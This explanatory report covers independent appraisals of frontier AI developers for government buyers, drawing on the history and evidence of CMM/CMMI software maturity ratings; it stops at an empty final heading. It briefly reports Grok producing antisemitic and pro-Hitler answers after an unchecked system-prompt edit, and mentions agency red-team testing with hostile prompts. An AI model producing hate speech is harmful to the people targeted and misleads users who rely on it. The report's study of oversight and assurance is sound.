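# Independent maturity and safety appraisals of AI developers as evidence for buyers and regulators

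## What is an appraisal of an AI developer, and why would a buyer want one?

An appraisal of an AI developer examines the company's processes and controls against stated criteria and ends in a rating, certificate or report. A control is any measure meant to prevent, detect or correct a failure, such as an access restriction, a review before release or monitoring of a model's behaviour. Buyers and regulators want appraisals because of supplier risk, which is the chance that a supplier's failure in safety, security, quality or continuity harms the buyer or the public, weighted by the size of the harm.

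Software suppliers to the US government have faced maturity ratings since the late 1980s, under what became the Capability Maturity Model, and food producers, aircraft makers and listed companies all have outside examiners. Such appraisals are new for frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field as of December 2025 and concluded that rigorous auditing of these companies, with deep access to non-public information, did not yet exist.

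### Two chatbots for a dollar or less

A US federal agency choosing a chatbot in the autumn of 2025 had rival offers from OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's company. In August, the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for the whole government, announced OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise at $1 per agency for one year (GSA, 2025). Seven weeks later, it announced xAI's Grok at $0.42 per agency for 18 months, with help from xAI engineers (GSA, 2025). Some Democrats in Congress and dozens of advocacy groups objected that Grok produced inaccuracies and hate speech, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies* (2025).

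The agency could compare prices and features and try both products, but it could not see how either company decides a model is ready for release, who can change the model's instructions, or how hard the staff tried to break the model before releasing it.

Some of this came out later, through unnamed officials. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026), the Pentagon's AI office declined to pursue Grok during the Biden administration, partly because xAI had done too little red teaming (attacking one's own system to find its weak points) and partly because Grok's training data was hard to trace. A GSA team also wrote a report on Grok's safety failures. According to The News International's *Elon Musk’s Grok faces scrutiny from federal agencies amid Pentagon-Anthropic standoff*, the team concluded that Grok-4 did not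 meet the safety and alignment needs of agencies for everyday work across the government.

The Pentagon reportedly agreed to allow xAI's Grok on classified systems. Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote in a March letter to the Secretary of Defense that it was unclear what assurances or documentation xAI had provided about its safeguards, and whether the department had evaluated them. By May the department had agreements with eight companies for its classified networks. In July, Warren (2026) asked in a second letter how the department had chosen them, and in particular why it had chosen Reflection, which had not yet publicly released a model.

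Many buyers choose on other grounds. The Energy Department's chief information officer told FedScoop, in *Energy IT shop not interested in Grok, Perplexity*, that the department would probably not add Grok because few staff had asked for it. Staff demand is a sensible criterion and easy to apply because a buyer can count requests, but the buyer has no comparable way to count careful release decisions inside a supplier.

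### The information gap

Economists have a standard model of this situation, which George Akerlof published in 1970 with used cars as the example. The version in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001) carries over directly. Suppose a share λ of suppliers is careless and the rest are careful. A careless supplier's product is worth w_L to the buyer, and a careful supplier's product is worth more, w_H. Buyers cannot tell the two apart, so they will pay at most the average:

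w̄ = λw_L + (1 − λ)w_H

A careful supplier that needs more than w̄ to make the sale worthwhile leaves the market. Suppose half the suppliers are careless, and buyers value a careless supplier's product at 40 and a careful supplier's at 100. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay up to 70. A careful supplier who needs 80 drops out, even though buyers would have paid 90 if they had known the supplier was careful. Only the "lemons" remain, and buyers will pay at most 40 for them.

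The fit with AI is loose in places. Frontier developers are unlikely to leave the market over this, and the federal prices of $1 and $0.42 carried no information about quality. Spending on safety is more likely to suffer because, as Brundage and colleagues argue, responsible developers bear higher internal costs, while less cautious ones can make similar claims for less.

There is some experimental evidence that even partial information helps. In *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), participants worked through tasks such as spotting deceptive hotel reviews. In each round they could hand the decision to one of ten AI systems, some of which were low-quality "lemons". With no information about the systems, people used AI too little when lemons were rare and too much when they were common. When the experimenters revealed each system's accuracy score but not the quality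 of its data, people avoided lemons at high rates. The gain was enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons, though it shrank when lemons dominated the pool. Even with full information, people delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. The experimenters supplied the scores, so the study did not test the hard part of the real problem, which is that sellers have a reason to exaggerate their own.

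### Screening and signalling

One answer to the information gap is screening, in which the less informed side offers a choice of terms that leads the other side to reveal what it knows. In Joseph Stiglitz's work on insurance, the insurer cannot tell which customers are bad risks, so it offers them a choice between full cover at a high premium and partial cover at a low one. People who expect few accidents choose partial cover, which reveals that they are lower risks. An AI buyer could screen suppliers by offering a higher price to any that accepts liability for incidents.

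In ordinary use, screening also covers the buyer's own tests. FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models* describes how GSA staff attacked each model with no system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation), then with a normal one, then with a hostile one. The agency approved "model families" that passed. Such testing requires a safety team, which many buyers do not have.

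The other answer is signalling, in which the better informed side acts. A careful supplier does something visible that a careless one would not find worth copying. In Michael Spence's example, employers could use a degree to judge ability even if it taught nothing useful, provided that able people found it easier to get. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, signalling can succeed only if it is sufficiently harder or more expensive for some senders than for others.

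For an appraisal, let G be the gain to a supplier from passing as careful. Let c_S be the cost of a favourable result to a strong supplier and c_W the cost to a weak one. The result separates the two when

c_S < G < c_W

Suppose a good certificate brings in $10 million of extra business. A developer that already logs its release decisions spends $2 million on fees and staff time to get one. A developer that keeps no such records would have to spend $15 million, so it doesn't apply, and buyers can use the certificate to tell the two apart. If the assessor asks only for written policies, both developers can get the certificate for $500,000, and the buyer learns almost nothing. Raising the fee doesn't help, because both developers pay it, and the certificate separates them only if getting it costs one more than the other.

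A certificate can also stop distinguishing strong suppliers from weak ones when a large contract depends on it. If a $50 million contract requires the certificate, the weak supplier will find it worth spending $15 million to get it. The buyer still gets a better supplier if that money goes on working logs and reviews. But if the supplier spends it on impressing the assessor, the result is decoupling, where a company adopts a standard on paper without changing its daily work.

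Spence's model also has an awkward outcome in which buyers expect nothing from a certificate, so no supplier gets one and buyers never see a reason to change their minds.

### What goes by the name of "assessment"

The differences between an "audit", an "assessment" and an "evaluation" matter to a buyer, though people use the terms almost interchangeably. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) treats third-party assessment as a set of closely related practices.

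| Name | Who does it | What they examine | Who receives the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The developer | Its own practices or models | Its managers, and the public if it publishes |
| Buyer's own audit | The buyer | Whatever the contract opens to the buyer | The buyer |
| Third-party appraisal | A body that is neither supplier nor buyer | Processes and controls, against stated criteria | The developer, and whoever it shares the report with |
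| Certification | A certifying body | Whether the organisation meets a standard | Anyone may see the certificate; the detailed findings usually stay with the developer |
| Attestation | An accountant or other assessor, who signs an opinion | Whether the supplier's description of its controls is fair and the controls work | Customers, usually in confidence |
| Model evaluation | The developer, or an outside evaluator | How a given model behaves under test | The developer, and the public if it publishes |
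| Public ranking | A research or advocacy group | Several developers, mostly from published documents | Anyone |

Certification, attestation and maturity ratings are all kinds of third-party appraisal. In a maturity rating, the assessor awards a level, usually from 1 to 5, for how well an organisation defines, manages and measures its processes. Accreditation is a check on the assessor, in which a higher body formally recognises the assessor as competent and impartial. This check matters more when the organisation under assessment chooses and pays its own assessor, which is known as an issuer-pays arrangement.

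Evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research test AI models or review a developer's safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe. A review of a safety case can come close to an appraisal, but a set of test scores for one model does not.

Involving a third party also does not guarantee an independent judgement. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, counts extra help with a company's own testing as one function of third-party assessment in its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). Such help may well improve the tests, but it does not give a buyer an independent opinion on the result.

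### Evidence about process and evidence about product

GSA's tests of Grok were evidence about a product, in this case how a given model behaves, while the Pentagon office's complaint about red teaming was evidence about the developer's process. The two kinds of evidence agreed here, but they can differ.

Product evidence has the advantage of being direct. In *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) gave several commercial models the same rubric for analysing AI policy documents. Grok tended to put more than 70% of its weight on a single aspect of a bill, while ChatGPT and Claude were more than twice as likely to recognise several goals at once. An agency that uses a chatbot to summarise legislation would want to know about this difference, which a study of xAI's management would not have revealed.

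Such findings go out of date quickly. Carvão and colleagues warn that the differences could change as vendors update their models. The Grok agreement named two models, Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast, and had an 18-month term. A company that releases a new model every few months will probably have replaced both before the agreement ends.

Even a short gap between testing and use can matter. According to FedScoop, Grok produced antisemitic and pro-Hitler answers in July 2025 after someone apparently added a line to its system prompt telling it not to "shy away" from certain claims. The underlying model need not have changed. A test from the week before could have been accurate and still useless, because the failure lay in who could edit the prompt and whether anyone checked the edit.

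That is a fact about process, and it is relevant to the next model as well as the current one. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose periodic deep reviews for things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, and automated monitoring for things that change daily. For a supplier like Reflection, with no public model to test in mid-2026, process evidence may be most of what an ordinary buyer could get.

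Process evidence is indirect, since a well-run company can still ship a bad model. Its value depends on its predictive validity, which is how well an appraisal result predicts later outcomes such as defects, delays, breaches or incidents. How much a good result should raise a buyer's confidence depends on how often weak suppliers also get good results. Process evidence was also scarce. Brundage and colleagues found that existing assessments were mostly one-off snapshots of models and seldom looked at how the company managed risk.

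### Whether a control exists, and whether it works

Suppose that after an incident like Grok's, a developer announces a control that requires a second person to approve every change to the system prompt. An assessor could check three different things.

The assessor first tests the policy's design by reading it and asking whether it would prevent the problem if everyone followed it. A policy that exempts urgent changes fails this test, since a bad edit may well be urgent.

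Next, the assessor can check whether the control is in place, meaning that the software refuses a change that only one person has approved. One demonstration is enough to establish this for the day it takes place.

Checking that a control operated over a period takes more work. The assessor obtains the full list of changes for, say, six months, draws a sample, and checks that each sampled change was approved before it went live. A good sample includes weekends and the days just before a launch, when people are most tempted to skip approval. This test is the most likely to reveal decoupling, because six months of honest records are much harder to produce than a written policy.

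A buyer who reads only that a developer "has" a control cannot tell which of these the assessor checked. In the more demanding audits that Brundage and colleagues propose, assessors would review release checklists and escalation logs and interview staff, to compare how people make decisions in practice with the policy.

### What an appraisal must answer

To count as evidence, an appraisal has to tell its reader what it covered, against which criteria, and how the assessor knew.

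Coverage means the sites, teams, products, controls and period that an appraisal examines. Narrow coverage can make a true finding misleading. Developers run many models at once, including internal versions and variants for particular customers, and Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor may correctly find the flagship product well controlled but miss a riskier system elsewhere in the company. Likewise, a secure public product offers little reassurance if thieves can reach the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) through a poorly guarded research system.

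Criteria matter because an assessor can confirm a claim that is too weak to be useful. If a developer claims only that it thought about safety before launch, an auditor can verify this without helping the buyer. Shared criteria would also let a buyer compare suppliers. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that the lack of technical standards for testing frontier models makes results from different assessors hard to compare.

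An assessor's evidence might be a signed statement from management, a conversation with the engineer who runs the process, or the logs themselves. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four assurance levels, largely by the evidence auditors use. At the lowest level, an auditor spends a few weeks to a few months testing one system from outside and relies heavily on information the company provides. The next level takes months and adds internal records and interviews across several departments. Audits at these two levels can catch honest mistakes but are less likely to catch deliberate deception. The top two levels are meant to address deception, but as of January 2026 they were not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

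## How did maturity ratings become a condition of selling software to the US government?

The US Defense Department began rating its software contractors because their software kept arriving late. *Can you trust software capability evaluations?* (O'Connell, 2000) reports that in the 1980s the department lost money and time by misjudging which contractors could build what it had ordered. *Introduction to Software Process Improvement* (Humphrey, 1992) cites an unpublished review of 17 major defence software contracts, none of which finished on time. They were scheduled to take 28 months on average and overran by an average of 20 months. One four-year project took seven years.

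The department responded in part by founding the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University in December 1984. Watts Humphrey, who joined the institute from IBM in 1986, recalled in InformIT's *An Interview with Watts Humphrey, Part 19* that the Air Force did not want the work the institute was doing. In 1986, the Air Force asked for a sound and consistent way to identify the most capable software contractors. The institute formed a joint team with the MITRE Corporation, and the team published a method in September 1987.

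### The 1987 method, step by step

*A Method for Assessing the Software Engineering Capability of Contractors* (Humphrey, Sweet and colleagues, 1987) assumes that the quality of software depends largely on the quality of the process that produces it, and that past experience is a good predictor of future performance. Later outcome studies examined whether ratings built on these assumptions predicted performance.

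A buyer using the method sent the questions out with its request for proposals, so contractors saw them in advance. A trained team then collected the answers in person, visiting each competing contractor for at least three working days. The same team made all the visits so that it would interpret the questions consistently. Before each visit, the contractor listed its major software projects at that location and recommended some for assessment. The team and the contractor then agreed on several projects at different stages of development.

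On site, the team went through the questionnaire with people from all the chosen projects together. It had 101 yes/no questions, and a yes always counted in the contractor's favour. Sixteen were about tools and counted towards a separate rating of the contractor's technology. The other 85 were about organisation and process, such as whether the contractor used a formal procedure to estimate the size of software, or whether it tracked problems found in code reviews until someone fixed them.

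The team used these first answers to work out a provisional maturity level, then asked for proof of the yes answers that supported it. Humphrey and colleagues supplied ten standard follow-up requests. If a contractor said a certain group existed, the team could ask for the members' names and recent minutes. It could check a claim about tracking reports by asking for the three most recent, and a claim about a tool by asking for a demonstration. Three consecutive reports, unlike a single demonstration, are some evidence that a control operates over time.

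At the end of the appraisal, the team told the local managers what it had found and let them dispute it. If the managers' plans for improvement mattered to the purchase, the plans became part of the contract. The results then went to the officials advising on which bidder should win.

### Turning answers into a level

To reach a level, a project had to answer yes to at least 80% of all questions up to that level and at least 90% of the starred ones, which the team considered more important. Humphrey and colleagues said in a footnote that they had set these thresholds "arbitrarily", for consistency. The table gives the five levels, with the thresholds as numbers of answers.

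| Level | What the organisation does | Questions added (starred) | Yes answers needed in total (starred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial | Works with ill-defined procedures, and may have serious cost and schedule problems | None | None |
| 2. Repeatable | Manages costs, schedules and changes by standard methods | 33 (12) | 27 of 33 (11 of 12) |
| 3. Defined | Defines its process in standards, reviews designs and code, and has a group in charge of the process | 32 (12) | 52 of 65 (22 of 24) |
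| 4. Managed | Measures the process and bases decisions on the data | 16 (12) | 65 of 81 (33 of 36) |
| 5. Optimizing | Analyses the causes of errors and keeps improving the process | 4 (4) | 68 of 85 (36 of 40) |

If a project's staff answer yes to 29 of the 33 Level 2 questions, including 11 of the 12 starred ones, the project qualifies for Level 2. If they also answer yes to 24 of the 32 Level 3 questions, again including 11 of the 12 starred ones, their combined totals are 53 of 65 questions and 22 of 24 starred questions, which is enough for Level 3. If they then answer yes to only five Level 4 questions, their total is 58 of 81, seven short of the number needed for Level 4, so the project stays at Level 3.

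Suppose the team decides that one of those yes answers, to a starred question, was wrong because the contractor does not require formal training for the people who lead its code reviews. The project still has yes answers to 52 of the 65 questions, but to only 21 of the 24 starred ones, or 87.5%, so it drops to Level 2.

The contractor's level was the average of its projects' levels. If it had two other projects, both at Level 2, it would score 2.33 before the correction and 2 after it. Humphrey and colleagues gave no rule for rounding.

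Running totals had an odder effect at the top of the scale, where a project could qualify for Level 5 while answering no to all four Level 5 questions. Yes answers to all 36 starred questions for Levels 2 to 4, and to 32 of the other 45, would give it 68 of 85 overall and 36 of 40 starred, which was enough. Real contractors probably never had such a profile, and a competent team would have noticed. Humphrey and colleagues called the scoring "relatively simplistic" and pointed out that the questionnaire also showed where a contractor was strong or weak.

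### The argument of 1991

By July 1991, the government's visits to bidders were called Software Capability Evaluations. That month, the magazine IEEE Software published an attack on the method, *A critical look at software capability evaluations* (Bollinger and McGowan, 1991), followed directly by a reply from the method's defenders. Bollinger and McGowan examined how evaluators arrived at their grades and whether the grades were statistically reliable. They concluded that the system was too flawed to repair and that the department should abandon it.

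Humphrey and Curtis (1991), in *Comments on 'a critical look'*, replied that the critics had misunderstood how the evaluations worked. The institute told evaluators not to base contract recommendations on maturity grades. A few years later, Curtis wrote in *A Mature View of the CMM* that the institute trained evaluators to compare the bidders' risks using a profile of each one's strengths and weaknesses, without scoring levels at all.

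This answers the charge of unfairness better than the charge of unreliability. An unreliable grade does little harm if nobody uses it, but then it is hard to see why the 1987 procedure ended by assigning one. The institute also couldn't control how others used the grade. Curtis recalled executives of respected companies repeating "Level 5 by 1995!" in the early 1990s, and complained that companies trying to reach the next level learned to give canned answers.

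Humphrey came to regret some of this. In InformIT's *An Interview with Watts Humphrey, Part 20*, he insisted that the model was meant to get people thinking about how they worked and was never a measurement of an organisation. But the Air Force had asked for a way to identify the best contractors. Curtis's account helps explain the mismatch. Humphrey had started from what he learned about successful and unsuccessful projects inside IBM, and judging bidders was a new use for a framework meant to guide improvement.

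The critics Bollinger and McGowan returned to the subject 18 years later in *A Critical Look at Software Capability Evaluations* (2009). They called 85 yes/no answers an "astonishingly sparse data set" for assigning a label that could bar a company from bidding on federal contracts. But they had a better opinion of the model's successor, which they now considered the best available list of necessary but not sufficient conditions for truly important software.

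### How evaluators worked in the 1990s

By 1994 the institute had changed the method to address part of the criticism. Evaluators now judged a contractor against key process areas, such as project planning, quality assurance and control of subcontractors. According to the Software Engineering Institute's *Software Capability Evaluation (SCE) Version 2.0 Implementation Guide* (1994), a team of four to six people still spent three days at the contractor's site. The team reported its findings on the contractor's strengths, weaknesses and improvements under way. The buyer could use these findings to screen bidders or as one of the criteria for choosing a winner.

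The missile defence programme was an early user of software capability evaluations, and *Conducting Software Capability Evaluations* (Fife, Brykczynski and colleagues, 1994) gives an insider account of its practice. Each contractor supplied information on seven to nine projects, and the evaluators chose three. This was better than agreeing the sample with the contractor, although the contractor still drew up the longer list. The evaluators prioritised the topics for each interview and asked for documents to support what interviewees said.

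The written findings were soon converted into ratings. Officials wanted a colour rating for an Air Force purchase and a number for an Army purchase. Someone choosing between bidders has to reduce many findings to something comparable, so a return to some form of grading was probably unavoidable.

The programme also used evaluations after awarding a contract, to check whether the supplier had kept up its process and made the improvements it had promised. Its directive required main contractors and subcontractors to assess themselves every year, and main contractors to evaluate their subcontractors every year.

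### From the buyer's visit to the supplier's rating

These visits were all audits by the buyer, and they were expensive for both sides. The government paid to evaluate bidders that lost, and a contractor bidding for several contracts might host several teams in a year. An appraisal that a supplier arranges once and shows to every buyer costs much less, and the supplier pays for it (an "issuer-pays" arrangement).

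The institute turned the 1987 framework into a detailed Capability Maturity Model (CMM) for software in 1991 and revised it in 1993. Work on a second version stopped in 1997, as Paulk recounts in a history of the model, in favour of Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI), which covers systems engineering and product development as well as software. By then several maturity models were competing, and the Defense Department wanted to merge them, according to *DoD and CMMI* (Schaeffer, 2005).

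CMMI came with a formal appraisal method, the Standard CMMI Appraisal Method for Process Improvement (SCAMPI), which has three classes. A Class C appraisal can be little more than a document review, and Class B is more thorough. Only Class A can produce a maturity level. A lead appraiser authorised by the institute heads the team, which examines a sample of projects from a defined part of the company, called the organisational unit. The maturity level applies only to that unit.

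For several years the rules around this method were loose. A level had no expiry date, and in a large corporation it was often unclear which unit had earned it. The department and industry tightened the rules in version 1.2, released in August 2006, after complaints that suppliers were working below their rated level. Schaeffer, Osiecki and colleagues (2007), in *Improving the Integrity of the CMMI Product Suite*, described the changes:

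- A rating lasts for at most three years, after which the supplier needs a new appraisal to go on claiming a level.
- The lead appraiser may not come from the company under appraisal, though other members of the team still may.
- The appraisal disclosure statement, which records what the team examined, must name the projects and organisational units and give the percentage of projects in the sample.
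- The institute reviews each result before the supplier may announce it or use it in a proposal.
- Defence contractors that want a buyer to consider a recent appraisal must post the disclosure statement on the institute's website.

Of these, the disclosure statement probably helps a buyer most, because it shows whether the appraisal team looked at the division that will do the work, and at how many of its projects. The three-year limit is more of a compromise, because a software company can replace most of a project's staff in that time. A rating also does not cover a unit that a supplier creates for a new contract. In one example from Carnegie Mellon University (2007), every contractor site on a programme held Level 3 or higher, yet an appraisal 18 months after the award found missing or outdated project plans.

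Schaeffer and colleagues also advised buyers not to rely on the overall maturity level alone. A supplier can ask for a capability profile, which gives a separate level for each process area. A buyer worried about subcontractors, for example, can check the supplier's level for managing them, which an overall Level 3 rating does not show.

### Was Level 3 ever compulsory?

Accounts seem to conflict on whether the Defense Department required contractors to meet a set maturity level. In 2002, Route Fifty's *Feds must weigh worth of vendors' CMM claims* reported that the department required "CMM Level 3 equivalence" from contractors on major systems such as weapons. In 2007, Schaeffer and colleagues, who worked on the subject for the department, wrote that it had issued no policy requiring any CMMI level, although many of its programmes asked for one in their tenders.

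The rule comes from an October 1999 memo by Jacques Gansler, the under secretary in charge of acquisition, which ISACA's *CMMI Acquisition Handbook* (2025) reprints in full. Gansler required an evaluation of every contractor developing software for the department's largest class of acquisition programmes, and described full compliance with Level 3 of the CMM as "the Department's goal". A bidder that fell short could still compete, but had to prepare a plan to fix the deficiencies and get the programme manager to approve it. The evaluation had to cover the business unit that would do the work, and Gansler encouraged buyers to reuse results up to two years old.

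So Level 3 was a strong default for the biggest programmes but never an absolute requirement. By April 2006 that had changed, and newer guidance from the department encouraged process improvement without mentioning levels. The department reasoned that many contractors had already reached Level 3 and that the aim had been improvement, not the rating. The 2002 report and the 2007 article are therefore each correct for their own date. The 2007 statement is also narrower than it looks, because Gansler's memo concerned the older CMM, not CMMI.

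Programme offices kept asking for levels anyway, probably because a level takes one line to write into a tender and a bidder either has it or doesn't. It makes little difference to a supplier whether the requirement comes from department policy or an individual tender.

Lloyd Mosemann, a former Air Force official who by then worked for a contractor, told Route Fifty that the rule did not cover typical defence IT projects of around $100 million, which he thought accounted for most of the failures. He also complained that large contractors could all point to a highly rated unit, but less mature units did most of the work because programme managers did not insist that the highly rated unit do it.

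Civilian agencies were mostly less strict, but at least one went further than the Defense Department. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs the federal health insurance programmes, made maturity levels compulsory in a December 2006 policy. CMS (2006) required Level 3 from IT contractors working on its payment systems, rising to Level 4 by 2012, and Level 2 from most others. The appraisal had to apply to the lowest unit that would do the work. Contracting officers could grant waivers.

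As contracts came to depend on maturity levels, more suppliers claimed high ones. Route Fifty reported that one organisation had reached Level 5 in 1993 and that 86 claimed it in 2002. Some of that increase must be real improvement, and some reflects tenfold growth in the number of organisations taking part. Buyers at the time could not easily tell whether a claimed level reflected real improvement, because the institute kept the results it received confidential and did not vouch for the levels companies published.

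### What officials are told to ask for now

ISACA, a professional association, has owned CMMI since it bought the CMMI Institute in 2016. Its handbook for government buyers tells them to request four things from each bidder's most recent appraisal:

- the appraisal number, the official mark and the expiry date
- the appraisal disclosure statement
- the briefing on the final findings
- the performance report, in which the supplier sets out its improvement objectives and results

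The first item lets an official confirm that the rating is genuine and current. A full "benchmark" appraisal is valid for three years and a "sustainment" appraisal for two. ISACA also publishes results on a website, but only for organisations that agree to be listed, so a supplier that isn't listed may still have a valid rating.

The disclosure statement lets officials check whether a rating is relevant. ISACA warns that an unrelated part of the company may have earned the rating, and suggests tender wording that excludes results from unrelated locations or divisions. Officials should name the domain as well as the level, because a Level 3 rating for services is not evidence about how a supplier develops software. CMMI now has eight domains, including development, services, security and safety.

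ISACA's sample clauses vary in strictness. One requires a bidder to reach Level 3 in development only by the time of the award. Another requires Level 5 in services from the main contractor for all contract work, and at least Level 3 from its subcontractors for the life of the contract.

Officials should read the handbook partly as sales material. ISACA puts the value of contracts with CMMI requirements at over $378 million as of the 2021–22 federal budget, or $1.7 trillion over the life of the contracts. The second figure is about 4,500 times the first, so at least one of them is probably wrong. The handbook's historical summary inserts "CMMI" into its quotation from Gansler's memo, which named only the older CMM. The summary also omits the fact that the department later dropped the Level 3 goal.

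The findings briefing is probably the most useful of the four documents for a buyer judging supplier risk, because it can describe weaknesses that a maturity level doesn't show. ISACA tells officials to ask for the briefing but gives no guidance on how to weigh its findings.

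## Did higher-rated software suppliers deliver better work?

Buyers wrote maturity levels into tenders before anyone had good evidence that a level predicted how a project would turn out. Goldenson, El Emam and colleagues (1996), in *Empirical Studies of Software Process Assessment Methods*, quote a supporter of process improvement who admitted in 1993 that "we still can't prove it". Later research has mostly linked higher levels to fewer and less serious defects, but the evidence on cost and schedule is mixed, and a company's level has proved a poor guide to how any one of its projects will turn out.

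### One division's climb to Level 5

The most careful favourable evidence comes from a study of one IT company. In *The Life Cycle Effects of Software Process Improvement*, Harter, Slaughter and Krishnan (1998) studied 30 software products from the company's systems integration division, which built a materials planning system from 1984 to 1996 while improving its processes. They used regressions to estimate how a product's quality, measured by the defects testers found, depended on the division's maturity, allowing for the product's size and complexity. They then estimated how quality affected development time and effort. A 1% improvement in quality went with 0.45% less time and 0.61% less effort, because staff had less work to redo. Quality rose with each round of process improvement, but by less each time.

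Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter (2000), in *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort*, studied what appear to be the same 30 products. They found that working at a higher maturity level took extra effort, but the resulting improvement in quality saved more than that, so products took less time and effort overall. Agrawal and Chari (2007), in *Software Effort, Quality, and Cycle Time*, cite the study's quality result as a 1.589% improvement for each 1% improvement in maturity.

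A 1% improvement in maturity is hard to interpret because the levels are numbered stages, not measured amounts. Treating Level 3 as 50% more mature than Level 2 would imply that moving up one level raises quality by about 90% (1.5^1.589 ≈ 1.9), but the numbering doesn't justify that assumption. The direction of the result is therefore more trustworthy than its size.

Another possible objection is that better processes catch only trivial bugs. Hewlett-Packard's experience gave this some support. Over nine years, it cut its overall defect rate by a factor of six, but critical and serious defects by a factor of only 2.5. Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter (2011) tested this in *Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?*, using 7,545 defects that one company recorded over 20 years while building a 7.7-million-line inventory system for one customer. The company rose from Level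 1 to Level 5 during that time, briefly falling from Level 3 to Level 2 in the thirteenth year. Outside teams carried out the appraisals, and the developer and the customer checked each other's defect records.

The researchers counted a defect as severe if it crashed the system or made an important function fail. They estimated the probability that a defect was severe, using the maturity level and the project's size, complexity and clarity of requirements. The table shows some of their estimates.

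| When someone found the defect | Type of project | Severe at Level 1 | Severe at Level 3 | Severe at Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After delivery | Average complexity | 80% | 54% | 26% |
| After delivery | High complexity | 83% | 50% | 17% |
| Before delivery | Average complexity | 64% | 58% | 53% |
| Before delivery | Large | 69% | 57% | 44% |
| Before delivery | Small | 58% | 60% | 61% |
| Before delivery | Clear requirements | 64% | 55% | 47% |
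| Before delivery | Ambiguous requirements | 63% | 61% | 59% |

The fall in severe defects after delivery is large, and those are the defects that hurt a buyer. Before delivery, higher maturity made little difference on small projects or when the customer had not made clear what it wanted.

Because these figures are shares rather than counts, they would also fall if users reported more cosmetic faults. The estimates for Level 5 rest on relatively little data, since half of the defects found after delivery came from work at an average level of 2.16 or lower. The company's level mostly rose over time, so anything else that improved over the 20 years, such as tools or knowledge of the customer's business, could account for part of the effect. Harter and colleagues checked team experience, staff turnover and team size, and none made a significant difference.

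The descriptions of the company match so closely that all three papers probably concern the same division. If so, they provide one long case study rather than three independent confirmations. Following one organisation is a good way to test whether better processes reduced its defects, because the customer, the system and the programming language stayed the same. But a buyer can't use it to predict whether a Level 3 bidder will do better than a different company at Level 2.

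### Comparing one company with another

Goldenson and colleagues summarise a Software Engineering Institute survey that tried to answer this question. It covered 138 people from 56 organisations in the United States and Canada, one to three years after each organisation's appraisal. The researchers approached a process improvement manager, a project manager and a respected developer in each organisation, and 83% of those who received the questionnaire returned it.

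Of the respondents at Level 3, 80% rated their organisation's ability to meet schedules as good or excellent, compared with 39% at Level 1. All Level 3 respondents rated product quality that highly, as did roughly three-quarters at Level 1. The figures for staff morale were 60% and 23%. The link between an organisation's level and its ability to meet budgets was weaker and fell just short of statistical significance. Customer satisfaction dipped at Level 2, and the researchers wondered whether customers disliked new limits on changing their requirements.

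All of this evidence is opinion from people who knew their organisation's level. The improvement managers were no more positive than the developers, which is somewhat reassuring, but staff who have just celebrated reaching Level 3 may view their work more favourably in general.

A smaller study by El Emam and Madhavji measured maturity in more detail and found less evidence that it mattered. It compared the maturity of 38 IT departments with how well each had worked out the requirements for one project. The quality of service to users had a correlation of 0.26 with how far the department had standardised its processes, and 0.22 with its project management. Standardisation therefore accounts for about 7% of the variation in service quality (0.26² ≈ 0.07), and in a sample of 38 this correlation could easily be chance. The only significant correlation with service quality, 0.58, was with how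 well the department had documented its mission and goals and aligned them with those of the wider organisation. None of the maturity measures had a significant link with the quality of the requirements documents.

Contract records are more useful to a buyer than opinions. Lawlis and colleagues used cost and schedule data from past US Air Force contracts and found that projects at higher maturity levels generally came closer to their targets. Their results covered only Levels 1 to 3.

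A supplier that comes close to its targets may still be slow or expensive. In *The Value of High Maturity to the Customer* (2009), Phillips, who led the institute's work on CMMI, explains that organisations reaching Level 2 often give longer or costlier estimates than before because they have stopped being over-optimistic. Honest estimates help buyers, but a supplier can also meet a target by setting an easy one, and the Air Force measures would not distinguish an honest estimate from an easy target.

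Agrawal and Chari studied 37 projects at four companies rated Level 5, the top of the scale. They tested factors that usually affect a project, such as staff skill and schedule pressure, but only the size of the software significantly affected all three outcomes (effort, development time and defects). Models built on these projects predicted effort and development time with an error of about 12%, and defects with an error of about 49%. They conclude that high maturity makes results more predictable. That may be right, but they had no lower-level projects for comparison, so the four companies might have been just as predictable without their ratings. Nearly all the projects were ordinary business software, which is easier to estimate than a new weapon system.

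Agrawal and Chari also cite a study by Krishnan and colleagues that found no significant link between process improvement and development cost. So the evidence on cost is mixed, even among academic studies of companies willing to share their data.

### The success stories

Case studies report much larger gains. As one Motorola unit rose from Level 2 to Level 5, its defects fell from 890 to about 126 per million standardised lines of code. A software division at Hughes Aircraft estimated that a two-year, $400,000 improvement programme saved it $2 million a year.

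Goldenson and colleagues give two reasons why such cases mislead. Organisations whose efforts failed rarely publish the results, and those at low levels seldom keep the records of defects and effort that a study would need. The consultancy Software Productivity Research filled such gaps by asking project teams to reconstruct missing data from memory. If a company didn't count its defects, the consultancy estimated them from those of similar companies that did. By its figures, clients that moved from the bottom to the top of its own seven-level scale cut defects by 90% and increased productivity by 350%. Numbers like these are very weak evidence for a buyer.

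CSIAC's *A Business Case for SW Process Improvement* (2021), a report for the US defence community, acknowledges that the benefits of process improvement in one organisation have been very difficult to translate to another.

### Would a second team give the same rating?

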